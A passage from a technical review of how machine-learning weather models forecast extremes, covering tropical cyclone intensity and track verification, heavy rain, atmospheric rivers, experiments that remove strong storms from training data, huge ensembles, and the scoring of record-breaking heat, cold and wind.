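- The network trained on ERA5 alone had track errors similar to those of the IFS, and its storms were clearly too weak from 12 hours onwards.
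- The network fine-tuned on operational analyses with rollouts of up to 72 hours, as in the operational AIFS, had much better tracks than the IFS, but its storms were still far too weak.
- The network fine-tuned on the same analyses in single six-hour steps kept most of the improvement in tracks. Its central pressures were about as accurate as those of the IFS, and more accurate beyond 36 hours.

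Cyclone Mocha, which struck Myanmar in May 2023, had a central pressure of 944 hPa about a day before landfall. Forecasts made four days earlier gave 946 hPa for the learned model without rollout training, 971 hPa with it, and 959 hPa for the IFS.

Rollout training favours smoother forecasts, which blurs the core of a cyclone. Skipping the rollouts makes the overall forecast less accurate, though the large-scale flow was still better than in the IFS. Rollouts cannot be the only cause of weak storms, because GenCast was trained without them and its storms are also too weak.

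### Correcting the intensity, or learning it from observed storms

One way to forecast a cyclone's intensity without reading it directly from the gridded winds is to train a second system to predict the first model's errors. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes AIFS-TC, which ECMWF and the University of Cambridge built to correct AIFS forecasts while leaving AIFS itself unchanged. AIFS-TC combines decision trees, which use figures such as the forecast track and intensity, with a convolutional network that reads the forecast wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. They trained it on the cyclones of 2016 to 2024, with extra weight on storms that strengthened rapidly.

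On the cyclones of 2025, the correction cut the average wind error:

| Maximum wind, 2025 cyclones | AIFS | AIFS-TC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average bias | Almost −29 knots | About −2 knots |
| Error when the storm intensified rapidly | About 70 knots | About 23 knots |

Across all cases, the average absolute error of AIFS-TC was about 11 knots, statistically indistinguishable from that of Google's cyclone model. AIFS's forecast therefore contains most of the information needed to estimate a storm's strength, although its winds are much too weak. AIFS-TC still underestimates the peaks of some storms that intensify rapidly (by at least 30 knots in 24 hours), and its first version corrects a single forecast rather than an ensemble.

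Google DeepMind trained a version of FGN, WeatherNext Cyclones, on best-track records of nearly 5,000 storms as well as on global weather data. It predicts each storm's track, strength and wind extent together with the global weather. It can forecast intensity well, although Chalumeau and colleagues found that storms in FGN were weak. The difference is probably because they measured storms from FGN's gridded wind and pressure maps, while WeatherNext Cyclones predicts storm strength directly.

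Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts of cyclones in 2023 and 2024 were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model uses data at 28 km, and a smaller version at 111 km also performs well, although forecasters had long considered very fine grids essential for predicting intensity. The developers do not yet fully understand why the models perform well at these resolutions.

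### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead, and checks its forecasts against the best tracks after the season. It measures skill against a simple baseline that uses only climatology and the storm's recent motion:

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_b is the baseline's error and e_f is the forecast's error. NHC's track skill at 48 hours was 72% in the Atlantic in 2025, so its error was 28% of the baseline's.

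NHC used learned models in real time for the first time that year. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found that the official Atlantic track forecasts beat almost all the models, including the usually reliable blends of several models. The exception was the mean of Google DeepMind's ensemble, which was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the DeepMind mean excelled from 48 to 120 hours. The Atlantic comparison leaves out the first two storms, for which DeepMind's forecasts were not available. NHC's staff could also consult the model before issuing their own forecasts, so the two sets of forecasts are not independent.

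Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, was hard to forecast because the steering winds were weak. Even so, NHC's average five-day error for the storm was about half its 2020–2024 average. According to NOAA, NHC's parent agency, DeepMind's model did as well as NHC or slightly better, and considerably better than every other individual model.

Learned models differed far more on intensity than on track. AIFS also had lower track errors than the official forecasts in 2025, but it showed no skill on intensity (Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026)). A study led by the University of Miami (2026) compared AIFS with the IFS in the Atlantic and found that AIFS could offer useful guidance several days before a cyclone formed.

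DeepMind's lead in track forecasting grew in 2026. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, published preliminary figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's five-day track error was as much as 30% lower than NHC's. The two were about level on intensity, and the best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a blend that weights several models and corrects their recent biases.

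Forecasters need forecasts that are consistent from run to run as well as accurate on average. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts were more accurate than NHC's, but at first they jumped erratically from one run to the next. NHC changes its forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy, because an evacuation order is hard to reverse every six hours.

The models differed more on Hurricane Isaias, which made landfall at Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US forecast a weaker, slower storm that would land farther west, towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while the learned models favoured Alabama or the Florida panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes how HurriLab, a weather technology company, scored the ensembles with the fair energy score,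 which is like the fair CRPS but uses distances on the map instead of differences in a single variable.

DeepMind's ensembles were clearly the best, followed by AIFS ENS and a new learned US ensemble. Both physics-based ensembles were far behind, with track errors more than double the five-year average. They also brought the storm ashore at least 24 hours too late, while DeepMind's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead. But NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's, the centre's director told Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

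The Atlantic had ten named storms in 2026, and only Isaias became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Most evidence for the year therefore comes from the Pacific or from weaker storms. Several people behind the published scores have also worked with DeepMind. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote its cyclone paper, as did James Franklin, the former NHC forecaster who compiled the 2026 figures, and Wallace Hogsett, HurriLab's founder. The scores compare forecasts with best tracks, which leaves little room for judgement, but an evaluation by a group that had no part in the model would be stronger evidence.

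### Heavy rain

The studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed conflict on heavy rain, partly because a model can have a low average error and still warn poorly of extremes. Over Bangladesh, GraphCast had the lowest RMSE and highest correlation for rainfall one to three days ahead. But for extreme rain, it had a lower threat score than ECMWF's model and GFS, and a larger share of its warnings were false alarms. Over China, AIFS had a lower RMSE than the IFS up to five days ahead, but which model was better for extreme rain depended on the score used.

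Learned models often beat numerical models on extreme rain when their forecasts have finer detail. A regional learned model with a 6 km grid predicted extreme rain from atmospheric rivers better than both the IFS and the 31 km global learned model that supplied its large-scale weather. FuXi-Extreme, which uses a diffusion model to sharpen FuXi's surface maps, beat both FuXi and HRES on threat scores for extreme rain worldwide. FuXi's rainfall forecasts, refined to 1 km over China, also beat HRES, although every model in that comparison, including HRES, underestimated the most intense rain. The weakness in Bangladesh may therefore be a weakness of coarse, single-forecast models more than of learned models in general. However, few of these studies compare learned ensembles with physics-based ones.

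GraphCast and FuXi captured the large-scale causes of the July 2021 floods in Henan, China: an unusually strong area of high pressure over the western Pacific, Typhoon In-Fa, and moist air converging on the province. From a few days ahead, GraphCast predicted the timing and location of the rain better than HRES did. But it underestimated the total, even in forecasts that began as the rain started, and HRES came closer. The storm broke China's record for rainfall in one hour, so the shortfall may partly reflect the difficulty of forecasting an unprecedented amount.

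### Atmospheric rivers

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air that can bring days of rain where it meets a mountainous coast. Forecasters locate one using the integrated vapour transport (IVT), the amount of water vapour that the wind carries through a column of air:

IVT = (1/g) · | ∫ q V dp |

Here q is specific humidity, V is the wind, g is gravity, and the integral runs over pressure from the ground upwards. Learned models have a lower RMSE than HRES for IVT and place the rivers more accurately. But when a program identifies individual rivers in the same forecasts, they are too small, too weak and too smooth. Along the US West Coast, HRES detected rivers better than five learned models did for the first four days. Aurora had strong RMSE scores for individual variables but was the worst at detecting rivers.

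For example, suppose the true IVT in a row of five grid cells is 100, 100, 400, 100 and 100 kg per metre per second, and the program counts a river wherever the value exceeds 250. A sharp forecast that puts the 400 one cell too far west has an RMSE of 190. A smooth forecast of 150, 200, 200, 200 and 150 has an RMSE of 114, but the program finds no river in it. The sharp forecast is more useful to a reservoir manager deciding whether to release water.

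The detection programs may favour NWP. Researchers designed many of them for the output of physics-based models and reanalyses, and a threshold suited to sharp maps will miss an atmospheric river in a smoother one. Lowering the threshold for each learned model, much as Chalumeau and colleagues did for cyclone winds, would help to distinguish missing rivers from weak ones.

### Windstorms

For winter storms on the US East Coast, learned models had RMSEs up to 20 to 30% lower than those of traditional NWP, and they captured the storms' main air streams 7 to 10 days ahead. Over Norway, the learned model Bris forecast strong winds better than the IFS, but MEPS, a physics-based regional model for the Nordic countries, was better than Bris at the very strongest speeds.

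Bris also did worse than MEPS for Poly, a storm that hit the Netherlands in July 2023. It missed the strongest winds near the storm's centre, and its winds and pressures violated basic physical balances. A forecast with these faults can still show that a storm is coming, but it is a poor guide to where the wind will cause damage.

Over the South China Sea, Pangu-Weather made a low-level jet of wind too weak and too small, while ECMWF's physics-based model made it too strong and too large. Because the errors had opposite signs, combining the two forecasts gave a better estimate of the jet.

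## Retraining without strong storms, and other tests of extrapolation

Most of the extremes discussed so far resembled something in the models' training data. Researchers call an event a gray swan if it is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain nothing as strong. Gray swans are harder to forecast because a network has to extrapolate, that is, give sensible results for states outside the range it was trained on.

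Training constrains a network only on inputs like those in its data. Suppose the cyclones in the training data have winds of at most 40 m/s, and those with stronger winds deepen faster. One network might continue that trend to 70 m/s and another might level off at 40 m/s, with the same training loss.

There are also reasons to expect some success at extrapolation. Over six hours, the weather at a point depends mostly on conditions nearby, and the same physical rules apply in mild and extreme weather. For example, wind carries warm air into a colder region in both. An event can also be a record in one place and ordinary in another. For instance, 45 °C would be unprecedented in Britain but occurs every summer in the Middle East.

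An early test used Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations that describes a very simplified form of convection. Scher and Messori (2019) trained small networks on only part of the system's possible states, and the networks forecast poorly in the part left out. Networks did generalise to new states of a related system, Lorenz-95, in which many points on a ring follow the same local rule. The atmosphere has features of both systems, so neither result shows how well a weather model will extrapolate.

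### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on a weather model in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained FourCastNet, an early learned model that uses Fourier waves to mix information across the map, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 with some storms removed. They started every network from random parameters because fine-tuning an existing FourCastNet would not have erased what it had learned from strong storms.

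To remove strong cyclones, the researchers deleted every state in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere between 30°S and 30°N. Cyclones in ERA5 are weaker than real ones, and in ERA5 this threshold roughly separates Category 3 to 5 storms from weaker ones on the five-category hurricane scale. The researchers also deleted the two states before each of the low-pressure states, because FourCastNet trains on two-step forecasts. Together, these deletions removed a quarter of the data.

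| Training set | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- |
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | States with a Category 3–5 cyclone anywhere in the tropics |
| Random control | An equal number of states with the same seasonal distribution, none of them with a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | States with a Category 3–5 cyclone in the Western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic cyclones | States with a Category 3–5 cyclone in the North Atlantic |

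Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, five on each training set, and each network took about a week to train on four A100 GPUs. The test storms were the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which they treat as Category 5. They ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states for each storm, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

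Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023, illustrates the result. In nearly all the forecasts from networks trained on the full set or the random control, the storm's pressure fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones, the storm weakened at first, then strengthened slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

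The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm crossed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day, but the deepening slowed sharply after that and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the crossing, these networks weakened the storm back towards the range of their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the network had become unstable. The random control did about as well as the full set, so the loss of a quarter of the data does not explain the failure.

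The problem did not show up in standard scores. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted storm tracks about as well as the others, and had similar RMSE and ACC over the globe and the tropics. They also did as well on Category 1 and 2 storms. A forecaster would therefore have had no reason to distrust them, and for Lee every ensemble member predicted a moderate storm.

The way strong storms were removed from the training data may make the ceiling on forecast intensity look stricter than it would be in practice. A storm at 990 hPa stayed in the reduced training set only if it did not drop below 988 hPa in the next 12 hours. The networks therefore learned from a biased sample in which storms near the threshold never deepened past it. The real historical record also has a strongest storm, but it includes the states that led up to it.

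### What the one-basin result shows

The networks trained without strong cyclones in one ocean did much better on that ocean's Category 5 storms than the networks trained without any strong cyclones. They predicted that all the test storms would strengthen, many of them to well below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong Pacific cyclones matched the full version on 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms.

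A network can therefore learn how strong cyclones behave in one ocean and apply it in another. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because the input implicitly encodes location. The remaining gap may come from having fewer examples. About 51% of the states removed to create the training set without strong cyclones came from the Western Pacific, and only about 9% came from the North Atlantic.

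Strong winter storms outside the tropics did not help the network extrapolate to strong tropical cyclones. These storms often have pressures well below 988 hPa, and they stayed in the training data unless they coincided with a strong tropical cyclone. But temperature contrasts drive them, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones. The relation between pressure and wind also differs, since low pressure outside the tropics often comes with fairly light wind. The network seems to need examples with similar dynamics, not just a similar value of one variable.

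The experiment covers one type of event and one architecture from 2022, trained on squared error to give a single smooth forecast. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to fail in the same way because those models learn similarly, but they did not test any. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports results on actual records that challenge the claim that learned models generally fail beyond historical extremes. Chalumeau and colleagues compared ensembles on 178 hurricanes, but all of the ensembles had trained on strong storms, so the test cannot settle whether that claim is true.

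### Dubai's rain and "translocation"

On 16 April 2024 a storm brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport, about as much as falls there in a year and a half. According to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier), one station in the country recorded 259.5 mm in 24 hours, reportedly a national record. In ERA5, rain averaged over a 100 × 100 km box around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm from 1979 to 2021.

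GraphCast nevertheless forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*). AIFS also forecast the event up to eight days ahead. FuXi got the time and place right five days ahead but predicted only about 25 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly well, so the case shows that learned models can forecast a local record, but not that they do it better than a physics-based model.

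Sun and colleagues attribute GraphCast's success to translocation, meaning that it learned from similar events of equal or greater strength in other regions, rather than to extrapolation from weaker events near Dubai. An ordinary mid-latitude low-pressure system caused the storm, and the training data contain many such systems between 20 and 50°N with as much rain, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. The southerly wind and the humidity near Dubai each had local precedents, but together they carried more moisture northwards than in any earlier case there. Similar combinations had occurred elsewhere.

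Their other evidence is less direct. They calculated how a small change in each input would alter GraphCast's six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai, and found that inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific had some influence. This shows where one forecast gets its information, not which past storms shaped the network's parameters. GraphCast applies the same small networks at every point of its mesh, so training on a storm over Florida changes the parameters used for Dubai even if no information travels between the two places during a forecast.

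In a later experiment, Sun and colleagues capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in similar storms everywhere except around Dubai, then fine-tuned GraphCast on the altered data for 2008 to 2017. This greatly changed its rainfall forecasts in the northern mid-latitudes but had little effect in the tropics, where different processes produce the heaviest rain. The result supports the idea that the model learns from storms with similar dynamics. But the model had already trained on the uncapped storms, so the test is weaker than retraining from random parameters, which Sun and colleagues considered too computationally demanding.

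GraphCast did much worse on storms that were extreme by global standards. For the five heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in 2020 to 2023, ERA5 gives about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, while GraphCast's five-day forecasts gave 30 to 60 mm. The training data included stronger cases. The Dubai storm's rainfall was modest by global standards, and its 55 mm is near the top of what GraphCast tends to produce five days ahead, which may partly explain why that forecast was accurate.

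Smoothing explains at least part of the shortfall. FuXi forecast about 25 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead, which is more than the local maximum in its training data. The event was equally rare in both forecasts, so rarity alone cannot explain the lower five-day forecast. Smoothing can make a model miss an extreme it could otherwise have predicted, so single-forecast models are a poor test of extrapolation.

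Messori and colleagues conclude from the Dubai case that a value that breaks a local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole globe. This is encouraging for regions with short records, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast an event stronger than any of its kind worldwide.

### A 7,424-member ensemble of summer 2023

An ensemble of 50 forecasts rarely contains an event with a probability of one in a thousand. Learned models run fast enough to make far larger ensembles, which can sample such events directly. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) started 7,424 forecasts on each day from June to August 2023 and ran each forecast for 15 days. They used 29 separately trained copies of the spherical successor to FourCastNet, with 256 starting states for each copy.

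The ensemble size was chosen based on how far its most extreme member would lie from the ensemble mean. For a bell-shaped distribution, 50 members reach about two standard deviations, about 7,000 reach four, and around a million would be needed to reach five. The forecasts used 18,432 GPU-hours and about two petabytes of storage. Training all 29 copies of the model took about 119,000 GPU-hours, based on the 16 hours on 256 GPUs per copy reported in *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024).

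Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, compared this ensemble with the usual way of estimating rare heat, which fits a statistical distribution to a small sample of maxima. For each place they took the highest temperature that each of ECMWF's 50 ensemble members forecast ten days ahead during the summer, and fitted the generalised extreme value distribution:

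G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

G(z) is the probability that a member's maximum stays below z. The location μ sets the typical value, the scale σ sets the spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is negative, as is common for temperature, the distribution has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. With μ = 38 °C, σ = 1.5 °C and ξ = −0.25, the limit is 44 °C and one member in a thousand exceeds 42.9 °C.

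Over 30.6% of the land, the temperature exceeded by one member in a thousand of the huge ensemble was clearly higher than the fitted distribution predicted, typically by 1 to 3 °C. Over 7.3% of the land, including most of Greenland and parts of Russia and Alaska, temperatures that high were exceptionally unlikely under the fitted distribution.

Part of that excess probably comes from a difference between the models. Over about 41% of the land, the fitted distribution was almost certainly hotter than the huge ensemble. The average of a 58-member sample of the learned ensemble also differed from the average of ECMWF's ensemble by more than 2 °C in many places. After Risser and colleagues subtracted each ensemble's average, the two were statistically indistinguishable over 97% of the land.

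Risser and colleagues isolated the effect of sample size within the learned model by fitting the same distribution to the 58-member sample and checking it against all 7,424 members. The fitted value was about 0.25 °C too low on average and 4 °C too low in a few places. Its 95% uncertainty ranges, about 2.7 °C wide, contained the value from the full ensemble at 91.7% of places. Statistical extrapolation from a small ensemble therefore worked fairly well on average but was unreliable at individual places.

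The result also concerns a different kind of extrapolation than the cyclone experiment did. The huge ensemble went beyond what a small sample implied about the summer of 2023, but Risser and colleagues did not test whether it produced temperatures beyond those in its training data.

### How to check an event that has not happened

In summer 2023, 5.8% of observed heat values fell outside the range of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 0.6% for the huge ensemble. But a larger ensemble has a wider range whatever its quality. If the real temperature were one more draw from a perfect 7,424-member ensemble, it would be the warmest only about once in 7,425 cases, or 0.013% of the time. The huge ensemble's miss rate of 0.6% is far higher, so its extreme tail is still misplaced or too thin in some places.

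Risser and colleagues checked the ensemble's high temperatures in Greenland against independent station records and found the temperatures realistic. Station records can show that a temperature is possible, but not that the model gives it the right probability.

Long simulations from a physics-based model offer a stricter test, because they contain many more rare events than the observed record. Researchers can train a network on such a simulation and compare its extremes with the simulation's own. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) does this for a simulation with a 3 km grid. The network closely matched the simulation's rain and near-surface wind up to values that occur once in a million, using less than a 300th of the computing. This shows that a network can reproduce rare extremes that are in its training data, but a test of extrapolation would also have to withhold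 the strongest events.

A model can also produce the right frequency of extremes for the wrong reason. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, studied learned climate models trained on ERA5 or on a physics-based model. The learned models reproduced the hot days in their training data, including the physics-based model's excess of them. However, they quickly lost the influence of earlier land conditions on summer temperature. Physical models carry this influence from week to week, partly through soil moisture. Dry soil can make a heatwave much worse, but the network behind the huge ensemble receives no information about the land surface.

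The same type of network did poorly when started from a warmer state. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) changed the conditions at the start of the 2017 storm over California's Oroville Dam to those of a future climate, and compared learned forecasts with a physics-based simulation. Within 24 hours, the spherical version of FourCastNet lost almost all of the difference between the future storm and the real one. Summer 2023 was much closer to the training climate than that future climate is, but the result is a reason to test the ensemble on other record years.

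These doubts matter most for engineers, who need estimates for events far rarer than any on record. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) analysed 10,560 simulated years from a climate model trained on ERA5, and the simulations included extremes outside ERA5's range. Berkeley Lab's *Using Machine Learning-based Weather Model Emulators to Quantify Weather Extremes* (2026) suggests using such estimates to assess the safety of critical infrastructure, and shows rainfall amounts for events as rare as once in 100,000 years.

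Paciorek and Cooley found that the statistical uncertainty is manageable, under the critical assumption that the learned model imitates real weather well. Simulating more years reduces sampling error but not the model's own error. In the cyclone experiment, running ten times as many forecasts with the networks trained without strong cyclones would have made the intensity estimate more precise without correcting it.

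### Proposed remedies

Giving rare events more weight in the loss, a common remedy, improves learning from the examples that exist. It is unlikely to help with a true gray swan, because the training data contain no examples to weight.

Another proposal is to build physical laws into the loss. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the wind V around a cyclone should satisfy

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

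Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the storm's centre, g is gravity and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the curved motion and the rotation. ERA5's storms obey this balance. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The networks trained on all storms forecast intensity far better than those trained without strong ones, so this violation does not explain why the latter failed.

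Adding simulated extremes to the training data is a more promising approach. Rare-event sampling produces them efficiently by running a set of simulations with a physics-based model, stopping those heading towards ordinary weather, making slightly altered copies of those heading towards an extreme, and keeping track of the probabilities. A learned model can quickly estimate which simulations are worth copying. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) applies this method to heatwaves in a simplified climate model.

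Ensemble boosting is a related method that restarts a climate model from slightly altered states shortly before an extreme. *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting* (2023) used it to generate plausible heatwaves hotter than the one in the Pacific Northwest in 2021. *Gray Swan Factory* (2026) describes a more targeted search for a small change to the starting state that turns an ordinary cyclone into an extreme one. Starting from Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which curved north to Canada, the search found a slightly different starting state that led to a storm like Hurricane Sandy of 2012. Such a search cannot find a storm that its model is unable to produce.

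Adding simulated data to pretraining reduced Aurora's errors on extremes, but that test did not withhold any type of event from training. Most global climate models have grids too coarse to simulate intense cyclones, so their data are unlikely to include the missing storms.

Generative models could also provide extra extremes, and there is now some evidence that they can go beyond their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tested StormGen, a generative model of rainfall. Its developers withheld from training all 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. They then generated 32 versions of each storm from its initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. Many of the generated storms fell in the withheld range and approached the longest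 and most intense real storms.

This result is more encouraging than the cyclone experiment, but the task was easier. StormGen was instructed to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecast model has to infer from the weather that one is coming. The withheld storms were also extreme in their combination of duration and intensity, so the training data may have included equally long storms and equally intense ones separately, much as GraphCast's had included wind and humidity like those of the Dubai storm.

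Researchers could test the simulated-data remedy directly by adding physically simulated Category 5 storms to the training set that lacks strong cyclones, retraining FourCastNet, and repeating the forecasts for 2018 to 2023. Sun and colleagues note that a simulated storm has to fit into a realistic global weather map, or the network may learn unphysical behaviour from the mismatch.

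## Forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

The cyclone experiment created an artificial gap in the training data, but researchers can also test models on a real one, because a warming climate keeps producing temperatures above any in the training period. In 2026 such tests led to a dispute. One group found that HRES forecasts records better than learned models do. Others replied that much of this difference comes from how that group scored the forecasts, and that learned ensembles forecast record heat better than the IFS ensemble.

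### HRES against three learned models

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) define a record separately for each variable, grid cell and calendar month. For example, a June heat record in a cell near Paris is any temperature above that cell's highest June value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. The thresholds stay fixed, so a second June day above the 1979–2017 maximum counts as another record. On land outside Antarctica, ERA5 has 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records at 00 and 12 UTC in 2020. About one temperature value in 1,100 was a heat record. These records are far from independent, because a single heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells for days.

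Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower errors than HRES for 2 m temperature at most lead times, and all three learned models did for 10 m wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest RMSE at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first days and shrank after day five.

The learned models' forecasts were generally too cool on record hot days and too warm on record cold ones. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind. The learned models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about as many as its own analyses contained, though slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

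Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in their training data, a limit that the equations in physics-based models do not impose. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), they advise weather services to run both kinds of model. Tandon (2026) reports in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

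The group repeated the comparison in several ways, and HRES stayed ahead in each:

- They tested 2018, when the tropical Pacific was in a different state.
- They kept only the largest excess over the record in each cell and month.
- They defined records over a moving 31-day window, which left 90,471 heat records and 18,054 cold ones in 2020.
- They took HRES-fc0 as the truth and tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's analysis.
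- They selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, keeping those in which GraphCast and HRES both forecast a record.

They also compared precision, the share of forecast records that happened, with recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. To trace the trade-off between the two, they shifted each forecast up or down by a multiple of its usual variation at that place and month. For all three kinds of record, HRES had higher precision at the same recall.

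### The forecaster's dilemma

Like the case studies of the Texas freeze, an RMSE computed only on record days ignores false alarms. If the record is 38 °C in the town with a 70% chance of 32 °C and a 30% chance of 40 °C, someone who knows nothing about the weather can forecast 40 °C every time and be exactly right on every record day. The score leaves out the seven false alarms for every three records. Forecasters who know this can get a better score by exaggerating than by forecasting honestly.

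The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the problem. It scores every day but counts only the part of the forecast distribution above a threshold t:

twCRPS = ∫ from t to ∞ of ( F(z) − 1{y ≤ z} )² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed value y was at most z and 0 otherwise. Replacing every forecast value and observation below t with t, then calculating the ordinary CRPS, gives the same result. The score therefore ignores the difference between 25 and 30 °C, but it penalises a forecast for assigning probability to temperatures above 38 °C on a day that stayed cool.

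With t = 38 °C, an ensemble with the true probabilities scores 0.98 on a 40 °C day, because it gave the record only a 30% chance. On a 32 °C day it scores 0.18, because it gave a 30% chance to a temperature above the threshold. The average over all days is 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.42. The table compares this with three other forecasts for the same town.

| Forecast | RMSE on the 40 °C days (°C) | Average twCRPS over all days (°C) |
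| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 40 °C | 0 | 1.40 |
| The mean, 34.4 °C | 5.6 | 0.60 |
| One random draw from the true probabilities | 6.7 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble with the true probabilities | 5.6 for its mean | 0.42 |

The forecast that is perfect on record days is the worst overall, a dilemma that Zhang and colleagues discuss. They address it with a precision–recall test and by selecting cases based on the forecasts. Precision accounts for false alarms, so the precision–recall test is harder to dismiss than the RMSE on record days.

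Selecting cases by forecast can bias the comparison. It keeps a case only if HRES also forecast a record, so if HRES adds information that GraphCast lacks, the true temperature on those days will on average be higher than GraphCast's forecast. Even a perfect estimate of the mean given GraphCast's inputs would look too low in that sample.

### How much averaging explains

Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the mismatch between an estimated mean and a single physical run. The town example shows the limits of that argument. On a 40 °C day, the mean forecast is 5.6 °C too low. The random draw is exactly right three times out of ten and 8 °C too low otherwise, so it is also 5.6 °C too low on average, and its RMSE is higher.

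The draw forecasts a record 40 °C with the correct frequency of 30%, while the mean never forecasts it. Averaging explains why the learned models forecast too few records, but it doesn't by itself explain why HRES had lower errors when records occurred, because a physical run with only the same information should have had higher errors than the learned models.

HRES must therefore be better than a random draw, and its overall errors also suggest this. A random draw from a perfect distribution has an RMSE 41% higher than that of the distribution's mean, but in the five-day Z500 forecasts that Bi and colleagues compared, the IFS error was only 12% higher than Pangu-Weather's. HRES starts from the best available analysis and runs on a fine grid, so for the first few days it largely predicts which of the possible outcomes will happen.

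A simple statistical model shows what follows from this. Suppose temperature at some place varies around its normal value with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and that two forecasts have the same correlation ρ = 0.95 with the truth. The sharp one varies as much as real weather does. The damped one shrinks every departure from normal by the factor ρ, which minimises the squared error. If all the values follow bell curves, then on days when the true temperature is d degrees above normal, the forecasts fall short by

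sharp: (1 − ρ) · d  damped: (1 − ρ²) · d

On days 12 °C above normal, the sharp forecast is 0.6 °C too low on average, with an RMSE of 1.4 °C, while the damped forecast is 1.2 °C too low, with an RMSE of 1.7 °C. Over all days, however, the damped forecast has a slightly lower RMSE, 1.25 °C against 1.26 °C. The two forecasts contain the same information, since one is a rescaled copy of the other.

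In this example the shortfall grows linearly with d, although the example does not involve the training data. Zhang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a failure to extrapolate. *Beyond the record* makes the same point that even an ideal forecast of the mean will underestimate extremes by more and more as researchers select more extreme outcomes. The example also fits the shrinking lead of HRES after day five. As predictability fades, a single run becomes more like a random draw, so its advantage on record days should disappear.

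Several other things could have helped HRES:

- **A milder target.** In the main comparison, ERA5 determined which cases were records. The learned models had to match ERA5's values, but Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against HRES-fc0, which was slightly less extreme in those cases.
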